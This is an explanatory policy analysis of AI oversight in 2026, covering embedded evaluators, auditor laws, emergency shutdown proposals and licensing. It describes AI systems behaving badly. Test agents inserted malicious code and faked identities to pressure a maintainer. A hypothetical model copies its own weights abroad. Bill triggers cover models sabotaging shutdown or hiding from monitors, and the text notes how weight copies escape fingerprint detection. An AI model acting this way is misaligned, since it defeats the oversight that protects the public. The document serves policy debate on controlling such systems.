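Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release, so they may miss problems that arise during training or internal use. On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since done this very differently.

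Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In October it also admitted six METR researchers, who received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Other evaluators have less power. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

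OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The fullest account of the terms comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the passages thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

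Apollo's terms leave OpenAI with much of the control. The company can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

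These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. More seriously, thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

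Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

Amodei's and Altman's pledges are not contracts. Neither is the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited as a reason for the assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo, by contrast, has a signed agreement and could probably enforce the access and publication rights in it. Anthropic would be bound by its promise not to block METR's reports if that promise is a term of their contract. METR's second OpenAI assessment and a longer Transluce project planned for 2027 still depend on further agreement. Normally only the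 parties can enforce a contract, and none of the reported terms requires a developer to delay a model or correct a fault.

A developer could give an evaluator such as METR more power by promising, in the safety framework that California requires, not to release a model until the evaluator had reported on it. The state could then penalise an early release, unless the developer had amended the framework first.

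### What the new laws do with a bad report

Governor Newsom signed California's two laws on AI auditors on 9 September. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these auditors and procedures for suspending any that do not meet them. A developer can pay such an auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result.

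Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the scheme is expressly voluntary, so no one has to hire an auditor before developing or using a model. Each recognised auditor must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, funding and independence, so the state might never hear of a dangerous model the auditor had found. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that a developer had an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive, which may help developers with good audits. A bad audit would not stop the model, but it could hurt the developer in court by showing that the company knew of the risk.

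AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A damning report from a registered auditor would not automatically affect the developer's model.

Illinois goes further and will require audits. A bad report will become public in redacted form and can help the attorney general seek a penalty, but the developer can keep the model on the market throughout.

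The experts the European Commission can appoint under Article 92 of the AI Act have the most influence of these evaluators. Their findings can justify a request to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but the Commission decides whether to make that request.

Under EU product law, some safety evaluators can veto the sale of a product. A company that wants to sell a pacemaker in the EU, for example, must first get a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has approved to check products. If the notified body refuses, selling the pacemaker is illegal. It can also suspend or withdraw a certificate later. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays for the assessment, but cannot apply to two at once for the same assessment and must disclose any earlier refusal. The AI Act uses notified bodies for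 some high-risk AI systems, including certain biometric ones, but gives them no role in approving general-purpose models.

### Should evaluators have a veto?

One argument for giving evaluators a veto is that developers have a conflict of interest. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model, and may be about to sell shares to the public, has to decide whether a warning is serious enough to delay its own product. With Astra, an outside body reported a worrying result, and the public learned the details only after the release. An evaluator with a veto could have insisted on an explanation before the release. A developer would also find it harder to give such an evaluator only limited access, because the evaluator could withhold approval until it had seen enough.

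But evaluators have their own conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and Faculty's owner, Accenture, runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors. METR avoids payment but would find it hard to work without developers' cooperation. If evaluators had a veto, developers would have a much stronger reason to seek out lenient evaluators or win over strict ones.

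Notified bodies have had this problem for decades. Germany's TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone until the authorities discovered it in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the rules then in force did not always require notified bodies to inspect products or make unannounced visits, though the EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory. Stricter rules can also cause delays. In 2023 the EU had to extend its deadlines for recertifying medical devices, partly because notified bodies could not keep up. Frontier AI models have far fewer experienced evaluators than medical devices do. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," one security specialist said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

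The tests may be too immature to decide a release. In July 2025, researchers at UK AISI criticised many studies of whether models scheme against their developers for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. The evidence has improved since then, and the 2026 intrusions were real events that can't be dismissed as products of a contrived test. But it remains hard to set a pass mark. An evaluator with a veto over Astra would have had to decide whether 29.2 per cent in a simulation with the filters off was too high for a product sold with the filters on, and no law or accepted standard settles that question.

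Someone also has to answer for evaluators' mistakes. In late July, during a UK AISI test, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI had left the agents connected to the internet. OpenAI counted 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. UK AISI disclosed the incident and has since tightened its security. As a government body, it answers to ministers and Parliament. If METR wrongly blocked a model, the developer would have no obvious way to appeal, and voters could not remove METR if it wrongly approved one.

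In the United States, giving private evaluators a veto might also be unconstitutional. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors, partly because it gave government power to private parties. In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company does much of the work, because a federal agency keeps the final say. A law that let evaluators advise an agency would therefore be more likely to be upheld than one that let them make the decision.

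It would be better for evaluators to test the model and report directly to a public authority, which would decide whether to restrict the model and defend that decision in court. A British parliamentary committee proposed dividing the work this way between UK AISI and a new regulator. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

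The authority could use private evaluators or employ its own. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry. Private evaluators are harder for a government to pressure, which matters after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and they already have much of the expertise. Whoever does the testing, the authority would need to see the evidence that developers now redact, and would have to respond to warnings by a deadline so that it couldn't leave them unanswered until the model was already on sale.

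## Should a government be able to order an emergency shutdown?

California's administration wants evaluators to give state officials their full findings and those officials to have the power to halt a dangerous model immediately. In Congress, a bipartisan bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Neither plan is law, and neither would make developers ask permission for each release.

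### California's proposal

Governor Gavin Newsom asked in September, after the summer's intrusions, for recommendations by 16 November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. UA.News gives its publication date as 16 November. Newsom released it on 18 November, with a summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

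UA.News reports that officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. If a model had misused its internet access, for example, officials might have to cut off that access and leave the model running. They would also have to lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

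The developer would have to obey at once, before any court reviewed the order, but could ask a judge for a temporary injunction. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

Developers would have to write plans for containing and shutting down their models, have the plans verified, and demonstrate that they could carry them out. The most useful demonstration would be a regular drill on the real system. During a drill, a developer might discover, for instance, that its security team relies on the model to spot intruders, so switching it off would leave the company exposed.

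The report also proposes ways to improve the evidence that officials would act on. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and would have to report more kinds of incident. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. It might also assign auditors to developers, who now choose their own. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reports.

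Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI described the report as including a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), but the Governor's release describes only a power to impose a cap, which officials might never use. A cap would be hard to define, although the computing disclosures would give officials something to measure. Engineers already use models to write code and run experiments, and a developer could keep one person nominally in charge of work that the model does.

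From 7 December, lawmakers can introduce bills to enact the recommendations, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu argues that the Fable 5 shutdown showed why the government needs a purpose-built power, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that set no risk thresholds and offered "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

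A draft bill that Lieu published, dated 13 July, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies only to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exempt every new model, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. A court would probably count the revenue from all of a company's large models. The bill might then also cover a model that the company uses only in-house, provided it sells other models.

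Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down. Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

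- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of economic damage
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission

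All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* therefore doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have triggered the bill. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the models have broken into another company's systems. The bill should settle this explicitly, since several of the 2026 intrusions began in tests.

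The bill would also have been little help against Fable 5, because nobody had reported a death or large losses and the model was doing what its users asked. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses models with inadequate guardrails. But the draft's emergency power covers such models only after a covered incident, while California's would let officials act on a threat.

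A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The maximum penalty is more than 14 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, but only about 15 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. The Attorney General could also sue for a court order, which even a very rich company would find hard to ignore.

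The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Other federal proposals appeared in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk management blog, counted three proposals from California and Congress, none of them law. The table compares California's plan and H.R. 9917 with the court-based alternative that Anthropic suggested to California.

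| | California's report | H.R. 9917 | Anthropic's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control | A covered incident that has occurred outside testing | An independent assessment confirms a risk of catastrophic harm |
| Who decides | State officials | Secretary of Homeland Security | A judge, at the attorney general's request |
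| Stage of the model's life | Probably any, since the proposed standards start with training | Mainly after release; internal use is unclear | Not specified |
| Time to review | The developer can go to court at once, but the order applies meanwhile | 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who has five days to answer; 60 days to petition an appeals court | The judge decides before the halt |
| Penalty for disobedience | For the legislature to set | Up to $20 million a day | Whatever the court can impose for contempt |
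| Status in early December | Recommendation | Introduced in the House | Suggestion |

### The first 48 hours after a model copies itself

Suppose a San Francisco developer uses a new model in-house to write software. At 2 am on a Monday, the developer's monitoring system finds that the model has opened accounts with two cloud companies and is copying its own weights to their servers, one in Oregon and one in Singapore. A supporter of the federal bill, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says models have already tried to copy themselves to outside servers in controlled tests.

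The first few hours matter most. If the weights take up a terabyte, copying them over a one-gigabit connection takes more than two hours, and a partial copy is of little use. The engineers cut the connection to Oregon before the copy there finishes, but the Singapore copy is complete.

Under California's proposal, the developer would already have a tested plan for this kind of emergency. It would have 48 hours to tell the state unless lives were at imminent risk, so officials might not hear until Wednesday. Suppose the developer reports at 8 am but wants to keep the original model running because its engineers think the model can help them trace the copy. The state could treat the logs as compelling evidence of a serious risk of lost control and order the developer to isolate the model. Its older chatbot could stay online because removing the threat would not require shutting it down. The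 developer could challenge the order in court that afternoon, but the model would stay isolated until a judge ruled otherwise. Officials might relax the order by Wednesday if an outside evaluator had confirmed that the original was secure.

Under today's law, no state official could order any of this. The developer might argue that the event did not meet SB 53's narrow definition of a critical incident. If it did, the developer would usually have 15 days to report it. The attorney general could ask a court for an urgent order under nuisance law, but would first have to learn of the escape and get evidence from the company. The US Commerce Department could send an export letter the same evening, but the weights would already be in Singapore, and American staff could lawfully keep running the original.

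Most developers would shut down the original without being ordered to, as OpenAI did in July. An emergency power matters when a developer disagrees with the state about the danger or is reluctant to lose an expensive model. In either version, the order to the developer would not switch off the copy in Singapore.

### Vague triggers

Laws that grant emergency powers need wording general enough to cover unforeseen events, but vague wording leaves developers unsure when the powers apply and makes officials hesitate to use them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that developers' own safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Legislators therefore have no standard industry threshold to copy into law.

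The federal draft defines lost control very broadly. The definition covers any model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so a customer service agent that started giving unauthorised refunds might qualify. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which limits what the Secretary can require but still lets the Secretary intervene over something trivial.

California's trigger requires a more serious threat but leaves more to judgement. American mine inspectors have long used a standard that is no more precise, ordering workers out of a mine when they find an "imminent danger", but they have decades of accidents to guide them, while AI officials have a few months of incidents. A statute could leave less to judgement by listing events that engineers can check, such as a completed copy of the weights outside the developer's control or a model that keeps running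 after a valid shutdown command. It could also keep a general clause for other threats, with orders under it lasting only a few days.

### Political misuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power in time to stop an attack, and thinks officials are much more likely to misuse it. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) also reports his fear of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires. That fear is more convincing for detailed safety tests than for a duty to be able to switch a model off, because a dependable minimum is most of what the public needs from such a duty.

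The objection that the government could misuse this power is harder to answer, since a court has already found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The President can fire at will the Secretary of Homeland Security and the two officials the Secretary would have to consult. If the company asks the Secretary to reconsider and gets no answer within five days, the draft treats the request as refused. The company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for that answer, and the court could suspend the order, but the draft sets no deadline for a ruling and no expiry date for the order.

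Congress considered a safer design in 2010, when a Senate cybersecurity bill would have let the President impose emergency measures on critical networks for 30 days at a time. Opponents still called it an "internet kill switch", and it never passed. An AI shutdown order could lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it, and the law could require the government to publish its evidence, apart from genuine secrets, within a month. Officials could still act the same night, but they would find it much harder to keep a disfavoured company shut down on a pretext. A quick hearing would also help an order made in good faith survive free speech and due process challenges.

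### Services that hospitals rely on

A mistaken shutdown could itself be dangerous. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations. If hospitals used a frontier model to summarise records or check prescriptions, a shutdown order that took effect within minutes could have similar results. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry about other businesses.

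The federal draft partly deals with this. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It could also require developers to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. After an order, the company would have to notify users where practicable. California's least-restrictive-measure rule should also protect hospitals when the danger comes from one feature or one group of users.

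An earlier version of the model is a good substitute when the danger comes from a new ability, such as better hacking, but a poor one if intruders have taken over the servers that run both versions. The hospital's software may also fail with the older model if nobody has tested the two together, so the shutdown drills should include major customers. The federal draft offers no compensation to a company or its customers if the order proves mistaken. Paying for proven losses would be fairer, though it might make officials too slow to act in a real emergency.

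### Copies outside the developer's control

Shutdown powers work best on a model that runs only on servers its developer controls. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu urges Congress to act because of hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", and his bill is well suited to such models. A developer that only publishes weights and runs no paid service would probably fall outside the draft bill, although Homeland Security could revise the definitions and would have to consider how companies make weights available.

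An order could still make published weights less useful to most people. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and needs a server with several expensive chips to run at a reasonable speed. Most users would rent such a server or pay a company that hosts the model. If officials could order large hosting companies to stop, casual users would lose access. But a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group could buy its own machines, and engineers can compress models to run on cheaper ones. RAND warns that people can alter open models with little oversight, so officials might not recognise a dangerous version.

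A thief who has stolen the weights will ignore a shutdown order. The developer can help investigators by preserving its logs, as the federal draft requires. If copies were running on hacked computers in the United States, the FBI might ask a judge for permission to delete them. In 2021 a judge in Texas allowed the FBI to remove malicious software remotely from hundreds of email servers. The FBI would first have to find the copies and show probable cause of a crime. Showing probable cause is harder if a model broke in by itself and no person intended it.

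Overseas copies of a model are the hardest to stop. The federal draft would let Homeland Security investigate outside the United States where the law allows, but an American agency cannot enforce a shutdown in a Chinese data centre. American companies, however, can usually switch off their own overseas servers from the United States.

### What cloud providers could do

Cloud companies are therefore often in a better position than the developer to stop a stray copy. Some also sell access to developers' models, as Amazon does with Anthropic's and Microsoft does with OpenAI's. A shutdown order has to cover those services too, or customers could keep using the model through them. Under the federal draft, a cloud company that earned enough from such a service might have to be able to shut the model down itself.

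The draft probably does not cover a company that only rents out computers. Such a company does not operate the model running on its machines and may not know what that model is. In the San Francisco example, nobody could use the draft to order the Singapore provider to act, even if it were an American company. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have dealt with this by requiring the operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer.

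A provider also has to find the copy. If the developer supplies a digital fingerprint of the weights file, the provider can search its storage for a match. But changing a single number in the file produces a different fingerprint, and encryption may hide the file. A provider can also look for suspicious behavior, such as a new customer suddenly renting dozens of advanced chips or paying with a stolen card. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large training runs, but it did not finish the rule under President Biden. Identity checks would help trace a rogue copy without letting providers read every customer's work.

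An emergency law should let officials send an order directly to the cloud provider, naming the account or server to freeze. The provider would need staff who could respond at night, and protection from lawsuits if it obeyed in good faith. The customer would need a quick way to object, because what looks like an escaped model may be a university's large experiment.

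## Should developers need permission before training or release?

Emergency powers help only if officials learn of the danger in time. Prior approval requires the developer to give officials evidence before going ahead. Governments already regulate medicines, aircraft and nuclear power this way. Four prominent proposals made since 2025 apply parts of that approach to frontier AI, but two of them would not let the government refuse a release.

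### How permission works for medicines, aircraft and reactors

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that it had made with a poisonous solvent and never tested for safety. The medicine killed more than 100 people. The law did not forbid selling a dangerous medicine, and officials could seize the bottles only because the label was false. The word "elixir" meant that a product contained alcohol, and this one had none. The next year Congress required companies to file evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

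Today a drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice. Before testing a drug on people, it must submit its laboratory results and trial plan and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can forbid the trial. Before selling the drug, it must submit trial results showing that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company bears the burden of proof, so a drug with ambiguous results stays off the market. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

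An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that each design meets published standards. For an airliner, the expected rate of any catastrophic failure must be below about one in a billion flying hours. The FAA can ground a design that later proves unsafe, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had left much of the checking of that aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

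Nuclear power is the closest precedent for licensing a training run. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. The regulator bases the first decision on the design, the site and the company's competence, because there is no reactor to test yet. Inspectors then work at the plant throughout its life, and the regulator can order it to shut down.

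### What a law on AI would have to settle

Legislators would first need a threshold for deciding which models require permission. They could base it on computing power, which a developer can estimate before training begins. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in roughly four weeks and 10^25 in three days. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. A threshold based on capability would be closer to the concern, but nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists. A threshold based on company size would exempt small firms even if they built dangerous models.

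The right evidence for granting permission depends on the stage, because a developer applying to train a model can describe only its own security, its containment methods and the results that would make it stop. When it applies to release the finished model, it can include tests of that model.

The standard of safety is harder to set. Aviation's figure is based on long experience of how parts fail, and frontier AI has no comparable record. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for particular patients, but a general-purpose model has millions of uses. The law also has to name the body that decides. Different proposals would give that job to the Department of Energy, CAISI, a new department or an unspecified agency.

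### Four proposals

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. They would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would report the dangers it found, but the bill gives it no power to block the release of a model with bad results. The programme's main purpose is to gather evidence. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, covering licensing among other things, and it would also develop options as drastic as nationalisation.

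The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 in the House, would require developers to get permission both to develop an advanced model and to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide whether to grant permission, and would have complete access to developers' data centres (Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold for covered models as 10^25 operations, which the department's secretary would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model. Read literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a security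 flaw.

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale arguably do that. The Standard describes a higher threshold, AI that surpasses people in most fields, so which models the ban would cover depends heavily on the exact wording. A company that broke the law could lose the right to operate, and decision-makers who acted recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years.

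OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI and, once it has enough staff and expertise, requiring it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), concludes that "mandatory" here is closer to "advisory". OpenAI has since called for shared "safety bars" that would determine when development should slow or stop, but an evaluator without the power to delay a release could not enforce them.

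Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could "block or deter deployment" if the results showed unacceptable risks.

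The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay is less like aviation regulation, because a developer would not have to wait for approval. An agency would review the published reports and could act if a report or evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these remedies as options and suggests that the agency might have to ask a court for each one.

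| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sanders–Casar bill | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly | "Most capable" models | 10^25 operations, plus $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of research spending a year |
| Reaches training? | Duty to supply information, no power to stop it | Yes, with permits and an initial pause | Periodic assessments only | Reports and security rules only |
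| Can the government block a release? | Only if the developer refuses to take part | Yes | No | Yes, on listed grounds |
| Status in early December 2026 | In a Senate committee | In committee in both chambers | Company proposal | Company proposal |

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, called for the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, both bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Wilkins doubts whether moderate Democrats will support the stricter bill. President Trump could also veto any bill, and Congress could override him only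 with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Standard describes his June order as ruling out mandatory licensing, but an executive order cannot prevent Congress from requiring it.

### Why make developers ask first?

The case for requiring permission is simplest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies if it has made a mistake. Opponents can fairly argue that this justifies a check before publication but not before every update to a hosted chatbot, which the developer can withdraw within minutes. However, a user may have already saved instructions for making a weapon before the chatbot is withdrawn.

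A regulator that can act only after people have been hurt would act too late to prevent the worst harms. In 1937, the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people before the law changed, and the first AI-assisted biological attack could kill far more. This argument for requiring permission is a little weaker because courts and agencies can already act against some threatened injuries, and an emergency power would let them do more. But they would still have to find the evidence themselves, usually in a company's private records.

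Prior approval also makes better use of what the developer knows about its own model. It gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, because missing tests count against an applicant that has to prove safety. If officials have to prove danger instead, the developer gains nothing by looking hard for it. Anthropic's biology tests neither ruled out a serious risk nor established one, so the model would have been blocked under prior approval and allowed if officials had to prove danger. But the applicant also selects and presents the evidence, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, so the regulator needs to run some tests of its own.

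### The case against permission

Licensing can protect the companies that already have licences. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The cost of testing is a fairly weak objection if the threshold is high. At $2 per chip-hour, the four-week run described above would cost about $140 million, so a test costing a few million would seldom keep a competitor out. A run of 10^25 operations would cost only $14 million, so the objection is more serious at that threshold. Incumbents could gain more by shaping the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measures of self-improvement with the developers, and Khan argues that whoever defines such a benchmark defines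 what counts as dangerous. A public body should therefore have the final say over what the tests measure.

The tests may not be ready. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or a model's progress towards improving itself. Amodei warns that fixed requirements of little value can take up 95 per cent of a company's compliance effort, and says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own scaling policy. A model can still be dangerous when the tests are poor, so a regulator could require precautions that don't depend on a test result, such as isolated test machines, strong protection of the weights and a gradual release. It would partly be guessing how much precaution is enough, which is a good reason to begin with very few models.

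Waiting for permission also has drawbacks. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in roughly ten months, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. Security teams may need the newest model to find flaws before criminals do. A review of hacking ability could be much quicker. The government's informal request delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. Biological risks are harder to assess, because laboratory trials can take longer than the model stays in use.

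Critics also warn that rival countries would keep developing AI while American companies waited. This is a strong objection to a long pause in training, especially one that begins before other countries agree to pause too. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek such agreements, but their pause would not depend on getting them. The objection is weaker against a month of testing before release, during which the developer could keep doing research. China already requires companies to get approval for public chatbots before launch, although it mainly reviews their content. A licence that required better security could also make it harder for a rival to steal a model's weights.

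Political favouritism is the most difficult problem, given the government's retaliation against Anthropic. An official who controls permits can block a company without accusing it of anything, by leaving its application unanswered. Anthropic's framework would limit the agency to listed violations, require equal treatment of equally capable models and give developers a fast appeal. These protections are sensible, but Anthropic designed them for an agency that has to act to stop a company. If developers needed approval before proceeding, a judge would also need the power to make the agency decide by a certain date. Officials can also exert pressure without a licensing law, as they did with GPT-5.6.

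### Notice, safety cases and insurance

A law could require notice and a waiting period instead of a licence. For example, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and normally wait 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they need a court order to block the deal. An AI regulator could use a similar period to test a model, delaying harmless ones by only a month.

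The effect of requiring permission depends heavily on what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under the 1938 medicines law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. From 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. OpenAI's blueprint would adopt automatic approval for AI. Khan suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension, which seems a better compromise. The Sanders–Casar bill has the opposite default, so delays in the Senate or a tight budget could prolong its pause for years.

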